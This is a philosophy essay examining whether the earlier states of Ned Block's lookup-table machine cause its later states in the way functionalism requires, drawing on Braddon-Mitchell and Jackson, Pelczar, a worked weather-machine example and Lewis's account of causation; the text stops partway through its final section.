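# Do the earlier states of a lookup-table machine cause its later states in the way functionalism requires?

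## Functionalism and the lookup-table machine

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states. A lookup-table machine is an imaginary device that stores in advance a reply for every possible course of a conversation and answers by looking up the right one. Philosophers often call it Blockhead, after Ned Block, who described it in 1981. Pautz and Stoljar (2019), in their *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work, credit the name to Frank Jackson. In principle the machine could keep up any conversation as well as a person, but Block and many philosophers since have found it obvious that the machine has no thoughts.

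That verdict is awkward for functionalists, because the machine has internal states with causes and effects. A functionalist who wants to deny it a mind must therefore explain what is wrong with those causes and effects. One proposal is that the state governing the machine's early replies causes the state governing its later ones in the wrong way. Whether this proposal works depends on what functionalism requires of internal states and on what happens inside the machine between replies.

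### Versions of functionalism

Functionalism is usually illustrated with pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple theory, on which pain is the state that tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Whatever state plays this role in a creature is its pain. It might be the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and some condition of silicon in a Martian. *What is Functionalism?* (Block 1996) makes a comparison with the concept of a carburettor, which applies to anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine, whatever it is made of.

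Functionalism defines a mental state partly by its relations to other internal states. This separates it from behaviourism, the older view that being in a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach showed in the 1950s that behaviour alone is not enough, because a desire leads to particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone held out to him only if he knows that it is an ice cream and has no stronger wish, such as to avoid a debt of gratitude. Functionalists accept this point and include the other states in the definition.

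Functionalists disagree about how much of a system's internal workings a functional definition of mind should specify. Input-output functionalism specifies the least. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook, compare it to the way we define an amplifier. Anything that turns inputs into correspondingly bigger outputs is an amplifier, however it does so. Similarly, on this view, anything that links inputs to outputs in the right way has a mind, provided that the causes of its behaviour are mostly internal. This condition excludes puppets, so if distant puppeteers produce all of Jane's normal-seeming behaviour, an input-output functionalist will not credit her with a mental life like ours.

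Common-sense functionalism asks for more. It takes the roles that define mental states from our everyday understanding of minds. People know, at least implicitly, that injury causes pain, and that someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. David Lewis, borrowing a technique from Frank Ramsey, showed how to turn such platitudes into definitions. One joins them into a single long sentence, replaces every mental word with a variable, and asserts that some states fit the result. For the simple theory of pain this gives:

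∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

To be in pain is then to be in the state that takes the place of x. Block (1978) points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that the method removes mental vocabulary from the definitions and keeps the vocabulary of inputs and outputs. A rival school, psychofunctionalism, uses the same method but takes its theory from scientific psychology. Both schools can set conditions on what happens inside a thinker, which input-output functionalism cannot. If everyday understanding includes some idea of how one thought should lead to another, a common-sense functionalist can require a machine's states to lead to one another in that way too.

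### Automata and machine tables

The earliest functionalist theories of the modern period, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, took their model from computing. A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of inputs I, a finite set of outputs O, a starting state, and two rules:

- a next-state rule, S × I → S, which fixes the next state from the present state and the input;
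- an output rule, S × I → O, which fixes the output from the same two things.

A machine table has one entry for each pairing of a state with an input, and the entry gives the machine's next state and its output. Putnam preferred a version in which the entries give probabilities, but the difference doesn't matter here. In his theory, a creature's mental states are the states in its machine table.

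Block illustrates the idea with an automaton that tracks whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states. If it receives a 1 in the first state, it produces the word "Odd" and goes into the second. If it receives a 1 in the second, it produces "Even" and returns to the first. According to Block, being in the first state is nothing more than being in the first of two states that are related to each other, and to the inputs and outputs, in this way. A machine made of gears or transistors could have such states.

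"So related" has to mean more than that the states can be paired with those in the table. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. Afterwards he pairs the bucket's physical condition at the first shout with the first state, its condition at the second shout with the second state, and the heat it gave off each time with the two outputs. The pairing fits the table, but that doesn't make the bucket an instance of the automaton. Block says a real instance must also satisfy the conditionals that the table implies, which specify the state it would have gone into given a different input. This requirement rules out the bucket, as well as a tape recording that happened to fit into a conversation, but not the lookup-table machine, which also holds replies to all the remarks that nobody happens to make.

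Each state in a machine table is a total state, the whole internal condition of the system at a moment. This fits people badly, because a woman may at one moment believe that it is raining, want coffee and have a sore foot, and a machine table has only one label for the combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists have since adopted Lewis's method, which allows a creature to be in many mental states at once. Total states suit the lookup-table machine rather well, because the only thing that changes in it is its place in a stored conversation.

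### Block's machine and its target

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Many readers took success in the game as a definition of intelligence. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, developed the strongest version of that definition in order to refute it. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being smarter than others.

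A crude definition equates being intelligent with passing the Turing test, which rules out the possibility that an unintelligent machine could pass by luck. Equating intelligence with a disposition to pass fixes this problem but still relies on a human judge, who may mark down an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or be fooled by a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program of the 1960s was about two hundred lines long and did little more than spot words such as "father" and turn remarks back into questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, as a large concession to behaviourists, that someone could define a "sensible" series of replies in purely behavioural terms.

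In his last revision of the definition, Block replaced "disposition" with "capacity". A paralysed person is not disposed to reply sensibly, and neither is a clever person determined to play the fool, but both have the capacity. Block called the result the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

This definition avoids the objections that defeated behaviourism about pain. A perfect actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent would seem to require intelligence. The lookup-table machine is Block's example of something that could do so without being intelligent.

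Block began with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour or less, an enormous but finite number. Some of these strings read as conversations in which at least one party's contributions are all sensible, and a large, well-funded team could in principle list them. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types out its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types out its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up, and a longer test requires only longer strings.

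The machine has the capacity specified in the definition. But Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that whatever intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He concluded that a capacity for sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing that produced it. He called the second claim psychologism.

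Block's psychologism is a modest doctrine. It requires only that at least one way of producing behaviour rules out intelligence. Martians might draw inferences by a quite different method from ours, much as one engineer might have a computer reason directly in English and another might have it translate everything into logical notation first. Denying the Martians intelligence on that ground would be chauvinism. Block said little about what the lookup-table machine lacks. He suggested that its information processing is missing a "richness", perhaps connected with general principles of learning and problem solving, and admitted that he wished he could say more.

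Explaining the machine's lack of a mind by how its states cause one another would fill that gap, though perhaps only for this machine. At the end of the paper, Block briefly described devices that imitate a person by calculation, for instance by computing the path of every particle in the person's body. These devices compute each state from the previous one without looking anything up. He thought they were arguably unintelligent too, but conceded that he had not made the case. If he was right, a fault in the lookup table's causal structure would explain why it lacks a mind, but not why these devices do.

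Some object that the original machine could never be built, since its table would need more parts than the universe has particles. Block replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely possible counterexample is enough to defeat. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give the same reply, and add that we can trust the verdict about such a remote case because it extends what people already think about familiar ones. For example, people already think that a man who can give the square root of a number only by consulting a printed table does not fully understand what a square root is.

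The idea is older than Block's paper. In their 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy observed that one could in principle design a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible stimuli. For any situation, "including past history", the machine would merely look up the response in a "dictionary". They wrote that it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not match our usual idea of it. Jack Copeland, who quotes the passage in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, describes the later versions, including Block's, as rediscoveries.

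Copeland also argues that the objection does not apply to Turing, who claimed to offer a criterion for thinking and later denied that he was trying to define it. A criterion only has to work in the actual world, where no such table exists. This seems right as a defence of Turing, but it does not help input-output functionalism, which is a theory of what having a mind consists in and so must be correct about every possible machine. Pautz and Stoljar hold that the example counts against any theory on which subjects with the same behavioural dispositions must be psychologically alike. They include input-output functionalism among these theories, along with Daniel Dennett's and Donald Davidson's accounts of belief and desire.

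Block hoped to make trouble for functionalists more broadly. Some of them had responded to strange cases, such as a robot run by a crowd of tiny people who copy the organisation of a human mind, by insisting that inner differences cannot matter to intelligence if they have no effect on actual or possible behaviour. The lookup-table machine rules out that defence. It does not refute a functionalism that sets conditions on the inner states themselves, as long as the machine fails to meet those conditions.

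### What changes during a conversation

Several different machines are called Blockhead, and they differ in what changes during a conversation. This difference matters a good deal to whether a machine's earlier states cause its later ones.

The first machine Block described is a string-searcher with a fixed list of strings. At every turn it starts a new search, matching the whole conversation so far against the list, so it needs a transcript that grows with each turn. Shannon and McCarthy's dictionary is similar, with the entire past history serving as the word to look up. An earlier turn affects a later one only through its line in the record.

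Block also described a tree-searcher, in which conversations that open the same way share a trunk and branch where they diverge. The programmers supply one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that might follow, and so on. A node is one place in this tree, with its list of possible next inputs and the reply to each. Its profile is the set of replies it pairs with those inputs. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use "active node" for the node that the machine will consult for its next reply. We can picture a marker resting on this node. Each input moves the marker one step down the tree, and nothing else moves. The machine needs no transcript, because only one route leads to each node, so the marker's position fixes the conversation so far.

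Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's version covers a whole life. They introduce it with chess. Experts could in principle prepare a tree that gives Black's best answer to every legal move by White, then to every move after that, and anyone who had the tree would play very good chess without necessarily being good at it. The "game of life" tree for a man called Jones works the same way. Its first row lists every combination of pressure, light, gravity and so on that could strike the surface of his body at the first moment of his life, and its second row gives the response Jones would make to each. The rows continue for, say, 150 years. A body that looks like Jones's, with this tree on a chip inside it, is his Blockhead twin, which behaves as he would in every possible situation without anyone operating it from outside. As in the conversational tree, only the active node changes, but each step is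 a moment of sensory contact with the world instead of a typed remark.

The tree needs a finite number of possible inputs at each step. To show that this requirement can be met, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point to the limits on how finely a creature can discriminate what touches it. Block had already argued for the same extension to a robot. He imagined a covering over all your sense organs that rounds off every stimulus, so that .111… units becomes .11, and claimed that sufficiently fine rounding would make no mental or behavioural difference. But he preferred to rest his case on a conceptual point. Martians might have eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like coarse newspaper photographs, and only finitely many sequences of such pictures are possible in a given time. No one would refuse to call the Martians intelligent because of that limit.

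Block described two stranger variants in reply to the objection that a table must run out while a conversation need not. In one, the strings are circular, and the end of a conversation joins its beginning after a thousand years or so. A marker would eventually return to nodes it had left. In the other, the programmers keep adding to the strings during the conversation. The table then changes over time, but the interrogator's remarks do not influence the additions, because the programmers never see those remarks. Block allowed that the programmers might discard strings that the conversation had made useless, which in a tree would mean pruning the branches the marker had passed by. The conversation would then alter the table, but only by removing what the machine would never have consulted again.

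The tree-searcher is the best version for examining causes, since so little in it moves.

### A small example

A real lookup table is too big to inspect, so a toy one is useful. Suppose a machine can receive only three inputs: "it's raining", "it's dry" and "umbrella?". It answers each weather report with "noted". It answers "umbrella?" with "yes" if the last report was of rain, "no" if it was of dry weather, and "I don't know" if there has been no report.

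An ordinary way to get this behaviour is with a state-updating program, which keeps running, reuses the same rules and overwrites a memory that affects its later replies. This program needs a single memory cell with three possible values: blank, wet and dry. There are three possible inputs, so the program has nine entries, one for each combination of value and input. Each entry gives the reply and the cell's next value.

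| Memory cell | "it's raining" | "it's dry" | "umbrella?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | "noted"; set to wet | "noted"; set to dry | "I don't know"; stay blank |
| wet | "noted"; stay wet | "noted"; set to dry | "yes"; stay wet |
| dry | "noted"; set to wet | "noted"; stay dry | "no"; stay dry |

This is a machine table in the sense explained above, with the value of the cell as the state.

The tree-searcher for the same behaviour needs a separate path for every course the conversation might take. Each node in the next table is named after the inputs that lead to it, with R for "it's raining", D for "it's dry" and U for "umbrella?". For example, the marker is at node RD after a report of rain followed by a report of dry weather. The tree covers three turns, after which the machine stops.

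| Node | "it's raining" | "it's dry" | "umbrella?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "noted"; go to R | "noted"; go to D | "I don't know"; go to U |
| R | "noted"; go to RR | "noted"; go to RD | "yes"; go to RU |
| D | "noted"; go to DR | "noted"; go to DD | "no"; go to DU |
| U | "noted"; go to UR | "noted"; go to UD | "I don't know"; go to UU |
| RR | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "yes"; stop |
| RD | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "no"; stop |
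| RU | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "yes"; stop |
| DR | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "yes"; stop |
| DD | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "no"; stop |
| DU | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "no"; stop |
| UR | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "yes"; stop |
| UD | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "no"; stop |
| UU | "noted"; stop | "noted"; stop | "I don't know"; stop |

The tree has one node for the first turn, three for the second and nine for the third, so 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes. With three inputs at each node, it has 39 entries. A fourth turn would add 27 nodes to the tree, but the state-updating program could handle any number of turns with the same nine entries. A string-searcher for three turns would need 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 complete conversations with three replies in each, or 81 stored replies. This is more than the tree needs because the string-searcher repeats the shared openings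 that the tree stores once.

If someone types "it's raining", then "it's dry", then "umbrella?", all three machines answer "noted", "noted", "no". In the program, the memory cell goes from blank to wet to dry and stays at dry. In the tree-searcher, the marker goes from Start to R to RD, where the machine reads off the last reply. The string-searcher begins with 27 candidate strings. Nine fit the first input, three fit the first two, and one fits all three. The last sentence of that string is "no".

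Over three turns, the machines would also give the same replies in every conversation that did not take place, so an input-output functionalist has no reason to treat them differently. Someone who reads machine tables does have a reason, because the tables differ. The tree-searcher is also a finite automaton. Its states are its nodes plus a final stopped state, and its "go to" instructions are its next-state rule. Its marker can never return to a node it has left, though the program can return to an earlier state. Five of the tree's nodes (R, RR, RU, DR and UR) have the same profile as the program's single state wet. Five more share the profile of dry, and the remaining three share that of blank.

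Nobody would say either machine has a mind, but the example is useful because we can see everything that happens in it. Someone types "it's raining", and the marker moves from Start to R. The current state and the input together determine where the marker goes, so if the input had been "it's dry", the marker would have moved to D. With the marker on R, the machine will answer "umbrella?" with "yes", which it would not have done from Start. When the marker moves, does one state cause the next in the way a mind requires?

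## The objection that earlier states do not shape later ones

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson think that the machine's earlier states do not cause its later states in the way functionalism requires. As functionalists replying to Block, they agree with him that the machine has no thoughts but disagree about how much the example proves. They think it refutes input-output functionalism but not common-sense functionalism, because our everyday understanding of minds already includes a condition that the machine fails to meet. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar (2026) answers them by defending input-output functionalism and accepting that such a machine would have a mind.

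Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson insist that everyone, whatever their theory, needs to explain what the machine lacks. Giving up input-output functionalism is not enough, because that view looks most attractive as an account of intelligence. A description of behaviour seems to leave out the distinctive feel of pain, but intelligence has no such feel, and we usually recognise it by a capacity to solve problems. If a machine can have that whole capacity without any intelligence, intelligence must require something more.

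### Explanations that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject

One might object that the machine lacks flexibility, since its programmers settled in advance everything it will do. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that if determinism is true, the past also settled in advance everything that people will ever do. Some philosophers have taken comfort in the randomness of quantum theory, but random fluctuations would not make an irrational process rational.

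This rejected explanation is easy to confuse with the one they go on to give, which also concerns what exists in advance. If determinism is true, the state of your brain on Monday and the events in between make its state on Tuesday inevitable. But the Tuesday state does not exist until Tuesday, and the Monday state helps to produce it. Determinism is therefore compatible with the dependence of later states on earlier ones that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson find missing in the machine.

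Another objection is that nobody could write Jones's tree, because nobody could know what he would do in every possible situation. The example's defenders answer that it does not require anyone to know this. They say there is a huge true account of how Jones would respond to every sequence of inputs, and we can conceive of a chip that stores it. This assumes there is a definite fact about what Jones would do in each case, which someone who believes in real chance might deny. Block's conversational machine does not depend on this assumption, because its programmers only have to find sensible replies.

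Like Block, they reply to the complaint that the tree is too big to exist by saying that a merely possible case is enough. They compare the case with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different liquid looks and behaves like water. The example shows that looking and behaving like water is not the same as being water, and it would show this even if no such planet could exist.

### The argument in steps

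Many of our concepts require a causal connection of the right kind. You see a chair only if the chair causes your perceptual state. The chair counts as one persisting object partly because its earlier states are responsible for its later ones, and something similar holds for the identity of a person over time. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that belief, rationality and intelligence are like this too. Their argument against the machine can be put as follows:

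1. A system thinks, or has rational beliefs, only if its earlier states cause its later ones in the right way.
2. In a lookup tree, the node that will govern a later reply already exists, with its whole profile, while an earlier node is active.
3. The past therefore affects which node is active, but it does not affect the profile of any node.
4. An earlier state does not cause a later one in the right way if it merely affects which of several existing states becomes active.
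5. So the lookup-table machine does not think and has no rational beliefs.

Step 4 is the least explicit step in the original, which supports it mainly with comparisons to sundials and recipes. The argument needs this step. An earlier node does have some effect on what happens next, so Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson need a reason for saying that this effect is of the wrong kind.

### Why thought might need the right causes

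The case for step 1 starts from rationality. Believing that the Earth is flat is not irrational in itself, but it is irrational for us because our other beliefs and what we have seen and heard ought to cause us to believe that it is round. Whether a belief is rational therefore depends partly on how it developed from earlier beliefs and experiences. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say the same about intelligence, because it centrally involves trains of thought where earlier thoughts cause later ones in the right way.

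In their main illustration, a brain scientist uses a probe to cause you to have the crucial thought in a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. You then announce the proof. The announcement is either a fluke or a sign of the scientist's intelligence, depending on why she used the probe as she did, but it is not a sign of yours.

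The example supports a claim about intelligence better than a claim about thought, because the probe causes a thought. If you can have a thought that did not arise from your earlier ones, then the machine's odd causal history does not by itself establish Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's conclusion that it has no thoughts. They could reply that such an isolated thought is possible only in someone whose other thoughts mostly arise in the normal way, but the probe example does not show that.

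They also say that part of what makes a state the belief that if P then Q is its tendency, together with the belief that P, to cause the belief that Q. Someone who accepted that if it is raining the match is off, and accepted that it is raining, but had no tendency to conclude that the match is off, would not really have the first belief. This condition concerns what a belief causes, whatever its origin. It suits functionalism particularly well because it makes causal relations between beliefs part of what beliefs are.

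### The two nodes

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson illustrate their objection by drawing part of a tree and picking out two nodes, *a* and *y*. The machine was at *a* when it received input 3, so *y* is now active. With *y* active, input 1 will produce output *b* and input 3 will produce output *c*. That *y* is active depends on *a* and the input received there, but nothing else about *y* does. Its possible inputs and the output recorded beside each have been the same since the machine was created. If input 3 had never arrived at *a*, *y* would have had the same place in the tree and the same entries, but the machine would not have used them.

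The weather machine is an example. While the marker is on R, after a report of rain, node RD already has the reply "no" beside the question "umbrella?". When someone types "it's dry", the marker moves to RD, and from then on the machine will answer the question with "no". The report of dry weather has changed what the machine will do, but neither that report nor anything about R has written the word "no" anywhere.

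Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson qualify their claim. They call the machine static only "for the most part". They say that the early state plays the wrong kind of role in causing the later one, so they allow that it plays some role. They also accept that the nodes along the machine's path depend on earlier stages in a "minimal sense", if being active counts as part of a node's nature.

Much depends on whether that sense is minimal. Being active looks like a trivial addition to a single node's long list of entries, but it looks more important for the machine as a whole, because the replies the machine is disposed to give at any moment are just those of its active node. Every input that moves the marker to a node with a different profile changes those dispositions. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson grant that the machine's overall input-output profile depends on its past, but say this is only because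 the past determines which existing node is active.

Their account of what the first node contributes is less clear. They first say that the activity of *y* depends on the nature of *a* together with the input. They later say that which node is active depends only on which earlier nodes were active and what inputs arrived, not on the nature of those nodes. The second statement is hard to accept for a tree like the one in the weather example, where "go to RD" is one of the entries at R, because changing that entry would change where the marker went.

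The two statements are consistent if "nature" in the second means a node's recorded replies. The replies listed at R do not affect where the marker goes next, and they do not produce the replies listed at RD. This reading matches Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's summary that the input-output profile controlling the machine at one time does not cause the profile controlling it at any later time. This is the most defensible form of the claim, and it is narrower than saying that the machine's past does not affect its future.

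### The sundial and the duck recipe

The later states of a simple device such as a sundial depend on its earlier states in a way that the tree's do not. Whatever enables a sundial to tell the time on Monday is a major cause of its ability to do so on Tuesday. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say the same of amplifiers and carburettors. People are more complicated. Your condition on Monday is still among the causes of how you respond on Tuesday, but your response also depends on what has happened to you and what you have thought about since. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson regard this dependence on intervening events and thoughts as part of what makes us flexible enough to be intelligent.

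Someone who builds a sundial on Monday doesn't have to do anything more to settle how it will behave on Tuesday. The same would be true if Frankenstein made a person, because what he made on Monday, together with whatever happened in the meantime, would determine the person's responses on Tuesday. But the makers of a lookup tree have to write Tuesday's nodes as well as Monday's, because Monday's nodes do not generate any of Tuesday's.

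The sundial is an imperfect comparison. A chip that stores a lookup tree is like a sundial in that it can work on Tuesday largely because it was intact on Monday. The contrast appears only if we compare the sundial with a node or a row of nodes. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have a reason for choosing nodes, since the active node governs the machine's next reply. But a critic who takes the whole chip as the machine's state will find plenty of dependence between its early and late stages. That dependence is just a matter of the chip staying as it was, but the same is true of the sundial, which nobody thinks has a mind. At most, then, the sundial illustrates something that a mind needs and that many mindless things also have.

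Their other comparison is with a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects what the cook does next, but not the contents of the sauce recipe, which was already on its own page. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say thinking is different because what we think at one time typically depends "in rich and complex ways" on what we thought before.

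This is the most helpful of their illustrations because it separates two kinds of effect that an earlier state might have. An earlier state may determine which state comes next, or it may contribute to what that next state is like. The example also shows that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson need to assume that the content of the sauce recipe is independent of the duck recipe, whereas a good cookery writer would have designed the sauce to go with the duck.

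### Which version of functionalism survives

Their conclusion has two parts, and one could be wrong even if the other is right. The verdict that the machine does not think is enough to refute input-output functionalism, which is false if Jones thinks and his Blockhead twin does not, whatever the explanation. The argument about nodes helps refute it only by making that verdict more credible.

The objection plays a larger part in the defence of common-sense functionalism. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that the requirement in step 1 is plausibly common knowledge, explicit or implicit. People know that what someone believes now depends on what he believed before and what has happened to him, and that a rational person's beliefs develop in a suitable way. If so, the roles that define belief in everyday understanding include this development. The machine's states do not play those roles, so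 common-sense functionalism correctly implies that they are not beliefs.

They add that we could have reached this conclusion more quickly. People judge the machine unintelligent when they hear the case described, without any experiment to show it, and common-sense functionalism is the version of the theory most carefully designed to fit such clear judgements.

The quick route is not enough by itself. If people deny the machine a mind because it is manufactured, or because they picture something like a toaster, they would be assuming that minds depend on something other than causal roles. Their judgement would then count against every form of functionalism, including the common-sense form. To show that it does not, a functionalist has to find a difference in causal role between the machine and a person, and give some reason to think people are responding to that difference. The argument about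 nodes is meant to do both.

### Whether the requirement is ad hoc

A critic may suspect that the causal requirement was added to the theory just to exclude this case. The chapter's plan gives this suspicion some support. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say at the start that if a creature in one of these examples really is psychologically unlike us, functionalists learn from the example which roles to include in their theory. A philosopher who treats every counterexample this way never has to give up the theory.

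In practice, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson do not always adjust the theory to fit people's intuitions. They also discuss the China Brain, an updated version of one of Block's earlier cases, in which the population of China runs an android by telephone, with each citizen doing the job of one neuron. Many people feel that this system has no mind, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that it has all the right roles and that a functionalist can reasonably deny the intuition. We can't take in something so large as a single thing, and a microbe-sized philosopher travelling through a human brain might make the same mistake about us. They trust the intuition about Blockhead partly because they can point to a difference in how its states cause one another.

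The history of functionalism also counts against the charge. When Block wrote about the theory in 1978, three years before he described the machine, functionalists already defined mental states partly by their causal relations to one another. They could therefore distinguish between two machines that behave alike.

Some philosophers who analysed mental concepts gave those relations a less central place. D. M. Armstrong, whose work prepared the way for functionalism, defined mental states in 1968 as states of a person apt for bringing about behaviour of a certain sort. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), Armstrong conceded a good deal to behaviourism while holding that mental states are inner causes. Pelczar reads him as an input-output functionalist, because Armstrong's definition gives no reason to distinguish between states with the same typical stimuli and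 behaviour. If Pelczar is right, a careful student of our mental concepts could describe them without mentioning how one thought should lead to another. Jackson's *Block's Challenge* (1993) appeared in a volume of essays in Armstrong's honour, along with Armstrong's *Reply to Jackson's "Block's Challenge"* (1993).

Pelczar, who is not trying to support Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, provides some of the best evidence that the requirement belongs to everyday understanding. He imagines someone who believes that the rooster is crowing, and that if the rooster is crowing then the Sun is about to rise. If this person infers that the Sun is about to rise, his new belief must depend on the other two. Someone who had the same three thoughts one after another without that dependence would not have inferred anything. Bad reasoning also requires dependence, since a person can't make a faulty inference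 if his conclusion didn't depend on his premises.

Pelczar also notes that a belief can depend causally on earlier beliefs without being inferred from them. Suppose the two beliefs about the rooster cause a stroke, and the resulting brain damage happens to produce the belief that the Sun is about to rise. The premises have caused the conclusion, but the victim has not inferred it. So people on both sides of the dispute accept, for reasons unrelated to lookup tables, that reasoning requires earlier beliefs to cause later ones in the right way.

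Pelczar thinks the machine meets this requirement. On his view, to have a belief is to have a certain input-output profile. The machine goes through the same profiles as the person it copies, and he claims that these profiles depend on one another in the same way, so that if the person would not have reached the conclusion without the premises, the machine would not have either.

This leaves step 4, on which everyday understanding is much less definite. People have views about whether a conclusion depended on its premises, but they probably have none about whether the later state must be newly made or may already exist and become active at the right time. Most adults, if asked for seven times eight, retrieve "fifty-six" from memory without working it out, and we still say that they know the answer. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson could respond that the answer is in memory only because of something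 that happened earlier, perhaps in a classroom, whereas nothing that happens to the machine ever adds an entry to its tree. That difference is real, but it concerns how the answers were acquired, and it would take further argument to show that a creature born with all its answers already stored could not think at all.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's treatment of another example is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of step 4. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook in English. They call the man Tex, let the room control a robot, and conclude that the whole system understands Chinese, although Tex does not. For the replies to reflect what came before, the book must change in response to inputs, and they remark that it could do so "even if only by leaving different pages open". A page that Tex leaves open is much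 like an active node. They might reply that Tex performs long calculations rather than just copying out finished replies. But the instructions in Tex's book also exist in advance, so their objection to the lookup tree would then have to be about how little calculation it does.

### Pelczar's reply

Pelczar quotes the argument and answers it. His Blockhead runs on a computer workbook of vastly many numbered spreadsheets, each with three columns. The computer finds the body's present sensory state in the first column, sends the signal in the second to the muscles, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. A single sheet would always give the same output for the same input, so a creature run by it could never learn. With many sheets, what the machine is disposed to do at a given moment depends on which sheet is open, and that depends on the earlier sheets and inputs. He concludes that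 the machine is adaptive, though by unusual means.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson had already granted these facts, so this part of Pelczar's reply does not answer their objection. He then asks why it should matter that every possible profile exists in advance. Pelczar imagines that, before his birth, a Demon with complete knowledge of nature wrote down in a notebook every input-output profile that his brain might ever have. The notebook would obviously not deprive him of a mind. One might answer that the notebook has no effect on his brain, whereas the sheets control the machine, so Pelczar changes the story. In the new version, his brain cannot bring about its own next state. At each moment the Demon chooses a page of the notebook according to the brain's previous states and the present input, and puts the brain into the state described there.

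Pelczar thinks he would still have all his beliefs and desires in this situation. He points out that many early modern philosophers believed they were in a similar situation, with God in the Demon's place. They may have been wrong about causation, but they did not contradict themselves by believing this.

The reply works well against any version of the requirement that says one thought must produce the next without help. If those philosophers could coherently believe that God produces each state of the mind on the occasion of the one before, then our concept of belief does not rule the arrangement out. The reply is less decisive against Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, because the Demon keeps restoring a complete human brain. Readers may feel that Pelczar still has a mind in the story because so much is going on in his head at each moment, and nothing comparable happens in an open spreadsheet.

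The Demon and the scientist with the probe both put states into someone's brain from outside. Yet most people would probably say that the scientist's victim deserves no credit for the proof and that Pelczar's thoughts remain his own. The obvious difference is that the Demon's choices depend on what Pelczar was already thinking, while the scientist inserts a thought unconnected to anything in her victim's mind. If that is why the cases strike us differently, everyday understanding requires later thoughts to depend systematically on earlier ones, and it may not matter whether the later thoughts were written on a page beforehand.

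## What the earlier state does and does not cause

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson direct their objection at "the state that governs the responses to inputs early on". In a tree-searcher, this phrase could pick out several different things. Suppose the weather machine has just received "it's raining", so its marker is on node R. Its state at that moment could be:

- the marker's position, meaning the fact that R is the active node;
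- R's own profile, the replies it lists: "noted", "noted" and "yes";
- the whole subtree that begins at R, made up of R and the nodes below it, RR, RD and RU.

R also has three "go to" instructions, or links, which send the marker to its next node. These links are not part of R's profile, and changing a link has different effects from changing a reply.

Whether the earlier state causes the later one depends on which of these we mean. Theories of causation help because we can apply their tests to the machine without first deciding whether it has a mind.

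### Moving the marker

By the simplest test of causation, counterfactual dependence, one event causes another if the other would not have happened without it. When the marker is on R and someone types "umbrella?", the machine answers "yes" and the marker moves to RU. If the marker had been on D, the machine would have answered "no" and the marker would have moved to DU. The marker's position therefore causes both the reply and the marker's next position.

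The simple test fails when an effect has a backup cause. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, gives the example of a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major, but they would still have advanced if either officer had kept quiet. Similarly, if the weather machine receives two reports of rain and then "umbrella?", it answers "yes". It would have given the same answer if either report had been missing, so by the simple test neither report caused the answer.

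Lewis replaces the simple test with a test of influence. He considers a range of alterations to the cause C, labelled C₁, C₂ and so on, which are ways the event might have gone that are not too different from what happened. C influences E if E₁ would have followed C₁, E₂ would have followed C₂, and so on, where E₁, E₂ and so on are alterations of E and at least some of them differ from one another. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference. Similarly, changing the second weather report to "it's dry" changes the answer to "no", but changing the first report while keeping the second makes no difference. The second report trumps the first in both the state-updating program and the tree-searcher.

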